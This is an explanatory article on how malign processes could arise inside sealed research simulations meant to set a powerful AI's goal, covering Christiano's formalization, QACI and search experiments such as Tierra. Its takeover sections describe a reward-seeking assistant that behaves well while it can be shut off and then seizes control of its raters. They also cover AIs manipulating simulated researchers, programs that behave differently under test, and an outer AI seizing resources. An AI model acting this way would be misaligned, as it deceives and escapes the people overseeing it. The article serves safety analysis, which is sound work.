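# Malign computations arising inside a sealed research simulation

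## What a sealed research simulation is

A sealed research simulation is a computation, closed to outside influence, in which simulated people do research. An AI in the real world then acts on the result. The idea comes from work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that would be safe to give a system far more capable than people, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. The simulation's designers postpone that task by describing a situation in which competent people would have as long as they liked to work out the right goal. They then try to build an AI whose goal is whatever those people would arrive at.

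A researcher in a sealed simulation might wake in a plain room with a desk and a terminal. A note on the desk explains that she is a simulation of someone who agreed to this last week, that the terminal will finish any calculation she gives it, however large, and that whatever she writes in a certain file will become the goal of a real AI. She can spend a century on moral philosophy or make copies of herself to argue with, but she can't contact anyone outside the simulation.

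### The parts and the seal

The outer AI is the AI in the real world whose goal is to run the simulation or to act on its result. The initial program is the simulation's starting state and rules, which the designers fix before it begins. It consists of the model of the researcher, the room, and the workings of the terminal. The researchers are the woman in the room and anyone she brings in to help her. The output channel is the part of the simulation's final state that is read and acted on outside, which in the scene above is one file. The libraries she builds and the drafts she throws away affect the outside world only if they change that file's contents.

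"Sealed" has two senses here. The first is that nothing gets in. The initial program takes no input after it starts, so no one outside can bribe, threaten or mislead the researchers. The seal is mainly meant to keep out the outer AI. An AI whose goal depends on what a person writes has a motive to get her to write something easy to satisfy, and a powerful AI that could reach her would probably succeed. Safety researchers have long discussed the "AI box", which confines a dangerous AI so that it can't reach people. The sealed simulation instead encloses the people so that the AI outside can't reach them.

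The other sense of "sealed" is that nothing leaves the simulation except its output file, which is all that people outside see. The simulated world has no network connection to ours and controls no machinery here.

The terminal offers unbounded compute, meaning that its specification sets no limit on memory or the number of steps. To specify it, a designer needs only the mathematical definition of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer, with as much tape as it needs) or an equally exact definition of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. Each calculation that returns an answer is still finite, and a program that never halts returns nothing and could hang the terminal permanently. But the researcher can check every possible proof up to a billion pages long, or run every program below a given length for a trillion steps each, so methods too wasteful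 for any real laboratory become the obvious ones to try first.

### Christiano's formalization

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the first exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The paper mathematically defines "indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the goal.

The definition combines a mathematical model of a particular human brain with an idealised environment containing an unbounded computer. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the brain model as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real person. The model interacts with the environment until the process eventually returns a number, which is the utility that the outer AI tries to maximise.

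The person in the environment begins alone. Early tasks would include making the place pleasant to live in and assembling colleagues, who could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people found by simulating whole worlds like Earth. Because the room contains an infinitely powerful computer, the person would also realize fairly soon that the situation is hypothetical, and might change their view of how much people in hypotheticals matter.

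The outer AI's utility is a number returned by a closed program, which takes no input and so returns the same number every time. The AI's behavior can still affect that number, because the researchers may simulate the outer AI, see how it would behave, and set the number accordingly. The AI's reasoning then occurs both on real hardware and inside the definition of its own utility, and if it reasons differently in one place, it does so in the other. Decision theorists call this acausal control, meaning that an outcome depends on a choice although no signal passes between them. The arrangement is strange, but it gives the researchers a good deal of freedom. They could, for instance, reserve the high numbers for an outer AI that replaces itself with a better design, and never have to express human values as a formula.

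Summaries tend to leave this out. In *Superintelligence 21*, the virtual person reports a value function, a rule that scores the ways the world might go. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay on Bostrom's book, has the simulated brain reflect for centuries and come up with a utility function. That version is easier to grasp and equivalent for most purposes, but it hides a weakness in the seal. A researcher who simulates the outer AI brings a copy of it inside the simulation. If the copy can manipulate her, the AI outside can influence the simulation through it. The initial program cannot prevent this by refusing input, because she built the copy from what she already knew. Her only protection is the caution she would need before running any other AI she had reason to distrust.

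Writing the initial program also takes more judgement than its mathematical form suggests. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. A designer might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, or might equally insist on keeping it because the capacity to go hungry is part of what grounds human sympathy. This choice could matter a great deal over centuries of simulated reflection, and the designers must make it before the simulation starts.

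Christiano did not regard the proposal as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but believed it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible. In a later reply to a forum question, *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separated two ideas in the post. The first, which later methods had mostly replaced, was the boxed human, defined as the simplest model consistent with a person's observed behaviour. The second was to find out what a person would conclude by specifying a favourable environment and seeing what the person does there. Christiano called this "explicit" extrapolation and thought it probably the more important idea, and later proposals kept it.

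### The insulated goal-program

In 2022 Tamsin Leake proposed a version in which the outer AI's goal is simply to run a program, which Leake called an insulated goal-program. This lets one group of people design the program while another designs an AI motivated to run it unaltered. The first group need not worry about a superintelligence working against them, because the AI gains nothing by tampering with the program. Running an altered program would use computing power without serving the AI's goal.

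The surest way to insulate the program is to make it fully deterministic, so that it unfolds the same way whoever runs it. Leake would ideally relax this a little and let the program take in a record of the world as it was before the AI changed it. Those changes would be extensive, because an AI whose main goal is to run a large computation has reason to turn everything within reach into computronium, matter arranged solely for computing. Leake accepts the loss of the physical world in the hope that people, or at least their values, carry on inside the program.

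The choice of what to put in the program is fairly open. It could contain a good world directly, or a procedure that searches for one, perhaps with roughly friendly neural networks grading simulated worlds. It could also contain simulated researchers with as much time as they need to work out alignment, which would make it a sealed research simulation. In that case the output may feed back into the program, so that the researchers' result determines what runs next on all the hardware the outer AI has gathered. A bad result would have no outside world left to escape into, but it would already control everything.

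Getting an AI to have such a goal is a separate unsolved problem. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, helps to state the goal because an agent's losses in that theory can depend on which programs are running. It does not provide a method for building an AI that has the goal.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Leake's next proposal, developed at the research organisation Orthogonal, is called QACI. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* gives the full name as question-answer counterfactual interval. The simulated researcher is a real person in the recent past, not in a specially built room, and the definition changes one thing about that past.

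Leake and Persson set out the mathematics of the design in 2023. A user's computer holds a file, the question, and some time later the user saves another file, the answer. The time between the two is the interval. The designers launch the outer AI only after the question exists. To find what the user would have answered to a different question, one starts with the world as it was when the question file was there, replaces the file's contents with another string of the same number of bits, runs this altered world forward, and reads the answer that the user saves in it.

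The designers themselves need to ask only one question, something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The definition treats the user's answer as mathematics and evaluates it. If the result is a function that scores each action available to the outer AI, that function is the AI's goal, and the AI returns the action it guesses will score highest. There is some uncertainty about which world the definition refers to and where the two files are in it, so the full formula weights and combines the scores from many candidate locations.

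Unbounded compute enters through the user's answer. The user has an ordinary computer and limited time, but can write down in an afternoon an expression that no physical machine could ever evaluate, and the definition still takes that expression's value. The answer may also include further questions to be put to the same user on the same day, each carrying notes from the one before, so a short interval can grow into a very long inquiry. This is why Orthogonal's list of posts files some of them under the "long reflection", the idea that humanity should take a great deal of time to settle its values before doing anything irrevocable.

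In a companion dialogue, Leake explains that the AI cannot change the scoring program's true result, because the program is deterministic and ignores all input. The AI is also "one-shot", meaning it returns one action, perhaps a single command for a Linux computer to execute, and then halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a second, better AI. Until then, the designers must also confine the AI by ordinary means, because its goal gives it no reason to care about the world around it, and it would take over that world for computing power if it could.

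The simulation in QACI is sealed against the outer AI, which comes later, but not against the user's own surroundings. Christiano's researcher starts out alone in a room, while the QACI user starts out on Earth with everybody else, so anything on the planet that could influence the user during the interval could also influence the answer.

### Running a program and reasoning about its result

Leake intends the outer AI to run the insulated goal-program on whatever hardware it can gather. Christiano's definition and QACI call for far more computation than any machine could do, but neither requires the outer AI to do it. An AI can act on good guesses about what a program would return without running it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's utility to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but infeasible to compute.

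The number of primes below that limit has about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits, too many for anyone to write out, yet the prime number theorem, a result from the 1890s, gives its size to within about one part in $10^{30}$ with a formula that fits on one line. But nobody knows whether the number is odd or even. Some facts about the result of an enormous computation can be found with little work and others are out of reach, so it matters a great deal which kind the researchers' verdict turns out to be.

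There is some reason to think an AI could work out the broad features of its goal without running the simulation. People can already say, without simulating anybody for a century, that decent researchers would not conclude in favour of torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do could say so too, and could avoid obviously bad actions long before it knew the details of its goal. Leake's dialogue makes a similar point by asking whether a certain boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. A literal answer would require computing the history of the universe from its first moment up to the boy, but anyone who knows him can make a fair guess, and an AI that does not know him can ask someone who does.

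How much an AI can learn about the verdict from the definition depends on how the designers write it. Suppose Christiano's definition replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash of the data, a short scrambled fingerprint, and an instruction to recover the original by trying every possibility. With unbounded compute the recovery succeeds, so the definition picks out the same person and the same verdict as before. But an AI that had only this definition could no longer learn anything about people from it, so it would have no idea what the verdict is. Leake and Persson would address this sort of difficulty by giving the AI much more information: a full explanation of the plan, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a language model.

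Orthogonal builds the distinction into its general approach, called formal-goal alignment. The goal should be one that would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to act well. Designing a limited AI that gets close enough to the oracle is a separate job. Even with this separation, an AI that is free to reason about the program may decide that the best way to learn the result is to run as much of the program as possible, and it might use up a great deal of the world doing so.

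Whether anybody runs the simulation makes little difference to the danger from hostile processes inside it, because the outer AI's goal is whatever the program would return if it were run. If a faithful run would fall under the control of something hostile in its third century, then an accurate guess about the result is a guess about what that hostile process would write, so the process could determine the output without ever having existed on any hardware.

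### What gets through the seal

A malign process is any process inside the computation that steers the output towards goals the designers do not share. The word does not imply malice. A program whose only goal is to make the output file contain a particular string of digits is malign in this sense if it can achieve it.

Research in a sealed simulation can also fail in ways that are mostly not malign. After ten years alone, the researcher may be resentful or mentally ill. She may use her unlimited computer for endless entertainment and never finish, or she may finish but be confused. These failures tend to produce an empty file or a poor theory, whereas a malign output is competent work done for somebody else's purposes. A researcher who wrote the wrong answer out of spite would technically count as malign, however. More time, more computing power and better company may well help a confused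 researcher, but a malign process can exploit the extra time and computing power.

The seal does give real protection. Suppose that the researchers build an internal AI, meaning any AI that they make or run inside the simulation, and suppose that it takes over. It may then control every simulated mind and machine in there, and it still cannot copy itself onto a server in our world or talk a guard into opening a door. If the designers deleted the output file unread, the outside would never know the difference. (Against the outer AI itself the seal is no protection at all, as Leake's computronium makes plain.)

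The designers built the simulation in order to read the file, and they have arranged for a powerful AI to take its contents as a goal. A malign process that controls the file can therefore affect the outside world without escaping the simulation. Narrowing the channel does little to prevent this. In Christiano's proposal the output is a single number, but whatever sets that number decides which conduct by the outer AI counts as success. QACI outputs a single action, which may be the launch of another AI.

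A malign process could come to write the output in four known ways. The researchers may build an unaligned AI inside the simulation, one with goals they do not share, and lose control of their project to it. A large search that they run through possible programs or simulated histories may produce a process with its own goals and the ability to pursue them. The mathematics meant to pick out the simulated person may instead pick out a hypothesis that imitates the person closely enough to go undetected but gives a hostile party's answers when the stakes are high. And if the designers replace the simulation with a model that predicts what the researchers would have written, the model may predict a future in which an unaligned AI has taken over and does the writing.

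## Simulated researchers who build unaligned AI

The researcher in the sealed simulation has to work out how to give a powerful AI a safe goal, and she already has a computer on which she could build one. The simplest way for the simulation to fail is for her to build a powerful AI before she knows what goal to give it. She might do this without being malicious or stupid, just because she wants help with her work.

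Real-world alignment researchers already get this kind of help from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten failings of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failings they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a held-out test. A simulated researcher who knew of such results would have good reason to want the same help, and she has a far better computer to run it on.

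### How a takeover could go

Suppose she spends her first year making the room comfortable and copying herself until she has forty colleagues. They work well for a few decades and then get stuck. One of them writes a research assistant, a program that reads everything the group has written and proposes what to try next. The group rates each proposal, and the program searches for those that will get the highest ratings. Its suggestions are excellent. Over the next few years the researchers let it run the libraries and look after the rooms they live in. They also have it summarise for each of them what the others have been arguing, because they never die and together write more than any one of them can read.

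The assistant's goal is high ratings. While the researchers can still switch it off, the best way to get high ratings is to do good research, so it behaves just as an assistant devoted to the research would. Once it controls the rooms, the libraries and the summaries, it can get high ratings more reliably by controlling the people who give them, or by replacing those people with something that always gives full marks. The researchers then lose control of the project, perhaps without noticing, and the assistant decides what goes into the output file.

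An AI that tried this inside the simulation may not need the money, machinery or human allies it would need in our world, because most of the environment is software. The initial program fixes the physics of the first room, and an AI running on the terminal may be unable to change that. But everything the researchers add to the room, including their colleagues, runs on the terminal, and whatever controls a program that maintains other rooms can affect the people who have moved into them.

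If she stays in the first room and only reads text from a screen, the AI has to persuade her, and unlimited compute helps it here too. The terminal must hold a complete description of her brain, because she used it to copy herself. An AI with access to that description can show a message to a copy of her, see what she does, erase the copy and try another message. It can repeat this a trillion times before sending the original the message that worked best. Nobody has faced this kind of persuasion, so her confidence that she would resist it is weak evidence that she would.

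A takeover does not always produce a malign output. An AI that cares only about a rating stored inside the simulation gains nothing from what the outer AI does. It may leave the file empty or keep the program from ever finishing, in which case the designers get no goal. The output becomes malign when the AI's goal extends outside the simulation, for instance because it values high ratings wherever they occur and can use the file to produce more of them outside. If the output of an insulated goal-program decides what runs next, even an AI that cares only about events inside would have a use for the file.

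Competent researchers would check their assistant's work, but how well they could do so depends on the kind of work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since people mainly have to judge it by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak test. The sealed researchers have a great deal of conceptual work to do, including much of moral philosophy, and an assistant's manipulations would be hardest to catch there. But the essay also predicts that automated empirical research will help a great deal with automating the rest. The forty colleagues have enough time to follow that order, so they could start with AI whose results they can test by experiment and use it to learn how to judge everything else.

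The simulated researchers might also start with a safer kind of AI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned, but expresses serious worry about future ones. If that is right, researchers who rebuilt something like a present-day language model inside the simulation might get a decent assistant. But the terminal also gives them access to a much cruder and much more powerful design.

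### Short programs that need unlimited compute

Building a highly capable AI in our world takes a large organisation, many chips and months of training. Many people have a chance to object, and weaker systems come first, which gives their makers some warning of what stronger ones will do. One person with the terminal can skip all of this by writing a few pages of code.

The best-known design of this kind is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically around 2000. AIXI is uncomputable, but a version with limits on program length and running time can be computed. This version treats every program below the length limit as a possible explanation of what it has observed. It discards the programs that don't reproduce those observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then uses the remaining programs to predict what would follow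 from each available action, and takes the action with the most predicted reward.

No physical computer will ever be able to run this design as it stands, because there are too many programs. There are about $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and running each for a trillion steps takes about $2 \times 10^{313}$ steps for a single decision. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. On the terminal, however, the researcher presses a key and reads the answer. If 1,000 bits are too few to describe her surroundings, she can type a larger number.

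The code leaves the reward unspecified, and specifying it is the problem she came to solve. Almost any reward simple enough to fill in on the first day, such as a number she raises when she is pleased, gives the agent a reason to seize control of that reward. Another known defect is that the design treats the agent as standing outside the world it models, so the agent does not understand that it could damage itself. Leake remarks that an AI of this general sort might drop an anvil on its own head. Such an accident would save the researchers from the agent, but frequent accidents would also give them a reason to fix the design.

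In fairness, the length limit works in both directions. A careful researcher could set it very low, watch a feeble agent for a year, and raise the limit by one bit. In our world expense forces something like this on everyone, whereas inside the simulation it depends entirely on self-restraint, because a limit of a million bits costs her no more than a limit of fifty. (A search through so many programs may also turn up hostile ones that nobody set out to build. The danger here is simply the agent that she meant to build.)

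### Why careful people might do it anyway

A prudent researcher would study the subject for a few centuries before touching the blank, but she might not keep waiting that long.

A simulated researcher may grow impatient even with unlimited time. In Christiano's version nothing outside is waiting for her, since the outer AI acts on guesses about the result, but she may understand this and still find the eleventh year of a proof unbearable. The work itself also adds pressure. A critic of the proposal pointed out in 2012 that the first person has to create a community, organise it so that it stays productive, and keep everyone's values steady, including her own, before the research has properly begun. The critic thought this far too hard for one person. An AI that could do the organising would then look like a prerequisite for alignment research, and she would be tempted to build it at the start,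 when she knows least about how to do it safely.

Loneliness has a similar effect. Another critic worried that a simulated researcher might innocently wish for an attractive companion and never get back to work. But a companion that adjusts itself until she is happy with it is also an agent with a goal, and she is unlikely to review it for safety.

Curiosity is harder to condemn, because it is part of the simulated researcher's job. She has read years of argument about what very capable agents would do, and the terminal could settle much of it overnight. She might well run an unaligned agent on purpose, in a closed-off part of the terminal, to study it. Defenders of indirect normativity count on such work, because researchers who can watch a quarantined process from outside may find its faults before they rely on it. But she has to let some information out of the quarantine to learn anything.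 Unless she can read the agent's inner workings well enough to ignore what it prints, she is in the same position as the designers outside, who read a file written for them by something in a sealed computation.

Copies of one person are appealing as colleagues partly because they start out in agreement, but after a few years of different conversations they no longer agree. They may come to differ over what belongs in their shared output file, for instance over whether animal suffering counts as much as human suffering. A copy who is losing such an argument believes that the whole future is about to go wrong, and she has a terminal on which she could build an AI to prevent it. If she suspects that another copy is considering the same thing, she has a reason to act before the other does. The designers could choose a larger and more varied group so that more people are looking for mistakes,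 but such a group is also more likely to fail through its own politics.

Even without a quarrel, some people who go away to think come back with different values. An old objection to extrapolating anyone's values is that small accidents may decide the result. The mood in which a person first hears an argument can affect whether she comes to trust it, and the arguments she trusts affect which ones she looks for next. In the discussion of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, one contributor suggests that values may be adaptations to an environment, including its society and culture, and observes that no society has yet arrived at a final set. On that view, people who spent a thousand years in a sealed room would develop values suited to living there.

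Caution is among the values that can drift. A group that has run ten thousand programs without coming to harm may start to regard its founder's rules as superstition. Drift can also produce an unaligned AI when the engineering is perfect, because an AI that shares the drifted values of its researchers does not share the designers' goals. A participant in the 2012 discussion described a case in which nobody makes a mistake. If reflection showed that egoism is correct, or that our real values have a large selfish component, the simulated people would have the outer AI look after them, and the people outside would get little or nothing.

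It is hard to say how much of this is a fault, because the designers want the researchers to change their minds about some things. Otherwise there would be no point in giving them centuries to think. Nobody has a test that distinguishes learning from value drift in advance, and a researcher whose values had drifted would probably describe the change as learning.

She may also lose her judgement altogether. The model of her brain is likely to contain small errors, and a model that behaves like her for an hour may not do so for a decade. She can also alter herself, for example by removing her capacity for boredom, and if she tries this alone, nobody will be there to tell her if it goes badly. Leake's dialogue on QACI considers a quicker route, in which a user with access to a mathematical oracle goes mad on realising that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. One character replies that some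 people, herself included, understand such a situation well enough to act sensibly in it. Her reply is a reason to choose the user carefully, but it is weak evidence about how anyone would actually behave.

Believing that nothing in the simulation is real may do no harm if the researcher reasons clearly from that belief. Leake's character argues that fictional people should try to steer the world that contains theirs, because it is probably more real, and that they can generally do so by cooperating with whatever its inhabitants seem to be attempting. A researcher who accepted this would care less about her room and more about the file. But she might instead conclude that the people she simulates do not matter, and simulate whole Earths in search of colleagues. One critic said no moral person would do this, since some of the simulated worlds would be horrible. She may decide that an AI that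 wrecked the simulation would destroy nothing of value, and forget that it would also gain control of the file. She may also doubt the note on her desk, since she cannot check that an outer AI exists. If she half believes she is in a psychology experiment, she will take risks that she would never take if she were sure the world was at stake.

### Who has raised the risk

People raised this danger as soon as there was a precise proposal. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's formalization, one participant treated running a copy of the outer AI inside the simulation as the same safety problem as running any other unaligned AI there. This usefully reduces two dangers to one, but it still relies on the researchers to avoid that danger by being careful.

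One comment in the discussion recommended keeping the initial program simple and focusing its design on safeguards that would encourage good research and prevent unaligned AI inside the simulation. Another pointed out that the whole plan depends on the assumption that people with infinite resources would learn to build a safe question-answering AI without first creating an unaligned one by accident. The commenter found this assumption reasonable but wondered whether it needed proof. Such a proof is hard to imagine, since it would have to cover how particular people would behave over centuries.

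A 2022 reply to the proposal for an insulated goal-program raised the danger again. It suggested that the program could simply contain a utopia, as long as the designers made sure that the inhabitants did not create an unaligned AI which "eats the utopia". It called this achievable, assuming the designers can build such programs at all. That seems plausible for a utopia, since people who are there to enjoy life have no particular need for advanced AI, and the designers could leave out the means of building it. Simulated alignment researchers, however, are there to study advanced AI and have the best computer imaginable for the job. A rule against building AI inside the simulation might deprive them of their main research tool, while it would matter little to the inhabitants of a utopia.

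The last open task for QACI in Leake's 2023 dialogue is to make the intervals resistant to someone launching an unaligned superintelligence within them, a problem one of the characters admits she had not really thought of. An interval lasts about a week, and in that time the user or any laboratory in the counterfactual world might launch an AI, which could then write the user's answer or forge one. As a partial defence, Leake's formula prefers the matching answer that comes soonest after the question, so that AIs which appear later cannot swamp the user's answer with forgeries. This does not protect against an AI that somebody launches before the user has answered.

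The user can also launch an unaligned AI indirectly. The desk computer could never run the brute-force agent, but the user can write the agent into the answer as an expression and have its value passed on in the next question. The next user would then open the file and find a message from a superintelligence. Leake suggests arranging many intervals in a large graph, so that if a user fails to return anything coherent, for example because they were hit by a truck, later users can notice and continue from someone else's notes. This handles incoherent answers, but an unaligned AI would return something coherent, and later users would have no obvious reason to set it aside.

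QACI avoids most of the trouble with isolation because no user spends centuries alone. Any drift has to occur in the notes passed from one interval to the next.

### How the risk adds up over time

Nobody has data to estimate the chance of such a takeover, but a calculation with invented figures can at least show what that chance depends on.

Suppose each year of simulated time has a 1 in 10,000 chance that an internal AI takes over permanently. The chance of avoiding a takeover for 10,000 years is then $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%. Over 100,000 years, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

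Now let the yearly chance start at the same 1 in 10,000 but decline smoothly, so that it halves every century. Small chances add up almost exactly, so the total over all time is close to the area under the declining curve:

$$\int_0^\infty 0.0001 \times 2^{-t/100}\,dt = \frac{0.0001 \times 100}{\ln 2} \approx 0.0144$$

The chance of takeover therefore stays near 1.4% however long the simulation runs. (If the yearly chance dropped in steps, once at the end of each century, the total would be nearer 2%.)

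The yearly chance of a takeover can also decline too slowly to keep the total chance low forever. For example, it might fall to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. The sum of these yearly chances has no upper limit, so a takeover is eventually certain, but the total chance takes about $10^{32}$ years to reach 50%.

| Simulated years | Constant yearly chance | Falls to a half, a third, a quarter | Halves every century |
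|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 8.8% | 1.4% |

The starting figure matters as much as the decline. If the yearly chance begins at 1 in 100 and halves every century, the total chance of takeover is about 76%, nearly all of it in the first few hundred years, when the researchers know least and are most likely to want an AI to organise their work. The number of people matters too. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to each person separately, a thousand people accumulate 10,000 person-years in a decade, which gives a 63% chance of takeover in that time. Copies of one careful person may do better because they share her caution, but they also share any blind spots she has.

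The simulation is deterministic, so a given initial program either leads to a takeover or does not. The percentage chances reflect the designers' uncertainty about which kind of program they have written. The designers would learn nothing new by running the same program again, because a researcher who gives in to curiosity in her fortieth year does so in every run.

For the yearly chance of a takeover to fall as the arithmetic requires, the researchers would have to get better at recognising dangerous programs faster than they find new reasons to run them. They would also have to keep what they learn, so that a copy made in the simulation's ninth century does not repeat an experiment abandoned in the second, and stay cautious even as their other values drift. This is not absurd, since people learn from mistakes and these researchers have time to be thorough. But people usually have to survive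 a mistake to learn from it, and a takeover is permanent. The researchers would have to learn from theory and from near misses, if they had any.

The chance that the simulated researchers build an unaligned AI would fall fastest if they first built a trustworthy AI to guard the terminal and stop anyone from running something dangerous. The chance might then stay close to zero for as long as the simulation lasted. But the guard would itself be an AI built inside the simulation, more capable than anyone it had to stop and in control of everything they ran, so any reduction in risk over later centuries would depend on the researchers getting the guard right the first time.

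The designers could instead try to keep the work short. Even if the yearly chance stays at 1 in 10,000, a project that finishes within a century carries a risk of only about 1%. Designers who expect the chance to stay constant would want a deadline. But deadlines make people hurry, so designers who expect the chance to fall would rather let the researchers take as long as they like. The designers have to build this choice into the initial program before it starts, when nobody has evidence about which expectation is right.

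## Adversarial processes that arise from search and simulated evolution

A researcher who refuses to write an AI can still create one by accident with her terminal. Many of the obvious uses of unbounded compute are searches, in which she describes what she wants, the terminal tries an enormous number of candidates, and she keeps whichever does best. She doesn't have to understand how the best candidate works, and it may be an agent with a goal of its own.

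### Selection, goals and deception

Selection is any process that generates candidates and keeps those that score well on some criterion. Natural selection does this with organisms, and machine learning does it with the settings of a neural network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns how a system works rather than its effects, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. The optimiser is the person who looked through possible designs for one that would hold water.

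A learned optimiser is an optimiser that a search has found. The researcher writes the criterion for the search, but the resulting optimiser has its own objective, which nobody wrote. Human beings are the usual example. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people make plans for their own ends, which may include having no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy that doesn't hold in detail, but it shows that selection can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from the selection criterion.

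Copying itself, pursuing a goal and scheming are abilities that a program can have separately, though discussions of the danger often conflate them. A computer virus copies itself without pursuing a goal, while a chess engine pursues a goal without copying itself or modeling its users. A scheming program models its users and deceives them to get something they would not knowingly give it. Experiments have shown that self-copying can arise easily without anyone planning it. The case that goals and scheming would also arise in the sort of search a sealed researcher would run rests on argument rather than experiment.

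### Programs that copy and exploit

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he placed a single hand-written program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. The system occasionally flipped bits at random. When the memory was 80% full, it began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that made errors.

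In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Programs find parts of their own code by looking for short marker patterns, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this fault measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra prevents programs only from overwriting one another's code, not from running it, so a short program that found no copying routine of its own would run a neighbour's. The parasite also had less code to copy, and Ray (1996), in *parasites*, put its speed of replication at almost twice that of its host.

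Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live alongside them. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor time went into making hyper-parasites. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. A 27-instruction "cheater" then evolved that sat between two such programs and captured control as it passed between them. Ray had designed none of this, and told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* (1992) that the variety had surprised him.

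Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, but the simulation in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) programs, each made of 64 random bytes in a very simple language. In every round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, even though nothing rewarded copying.

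The experimenters checked whether these runs had happened to start with a working copier. Within 128 rounds, copiers took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs when the experimenters planted a copier at the start. Takeovers also occurred without random mutation. They concluded that copiers came mostly from programs rewriting themselves and one another. Copiers also emerged in versions of the language Forth and in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, but not in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the team could write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance, although none emerged in a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte copier.

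Members of the same Google team have since revised part of this account. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that can recognise a copier before it spreads. The interacting programs produced their first copier after about 5 million candidates on average. Drawing 64-byte strings uniformly at random took 29 million, but tuning the random draw to favour useful bytes cut this to 94,000. So interaction is not an especially good way to find copiers, though a copier needs it to take over.

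If about one random string in 29 million is a copier, as in that language, a researcher who tries every possible program will run a vast number of them. As long as the terminal gives each candidate a separate memory, a copier has nothing to overwrite and the search continues. Copiers become a problem if she lets candidates share memory and evolve.

A researcher might let self-copying evolve in a simulation to breed programs that solve problems. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, using 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 groups, each assigned a different polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers for three inputs got more chances to interact with others, but it still had to evolve its own means of copying. Copying and calculation did emerge together. However,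 the earliest successful copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and as they spread they overwrote programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. That number recovered once a more compact copier left room for other code. A control version with copying built in solved more of the harder tasks, so a researcher who only wants solutions has little reason to let copying evolve.

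In another part of the experiment, programs that took longer over their calculation got fewer chances to interact. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during the test. The test placed its input in a memory slot that otherwise always held zero, and these programs stopped early whenever the slot was not zero. They still had to answer correctly to benefit. The mechanism is one conditional instruction responding to one number, and it only slightly resembles an AI noticing an evaluation. Nothing in these 32-byte programs represents an examiner or a reason to mislead one. The result does show that behaviour under test can differ from behaviour elsewhere as soon as some cue separates the two and programs benefit from responding to it.

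These experiments demonstrate unplanned replication and exploitation, but not scheming. A Tierran parasite runs its neighbour's code because a search for a marker happened to end there. (Programs can also fight because somebody set them to. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game whose object is to crash the opponent's program, so the hostility there was part of the design.)

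### Searching for a program that passes a test

Suppose the researcher and her colleagues have debated 10,000 questions in moral philosophy and recorded their verdicts. She wants a program that will answer new questions as they would. She has the terminal run every program in order of length, each for up to a trillion steps, and return the shortest one that reproduces all 10,000 verdicts.

The search may well select an optimiser, because an optimiser can be a very compact way of doing something complicated. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze with 100,000 forks. A list of the turns through it takes about 100,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program might take a few thousand. If the program gets the maze as input, a search for the shortest code will therefore find the general solver, even though the test contained only one maze.

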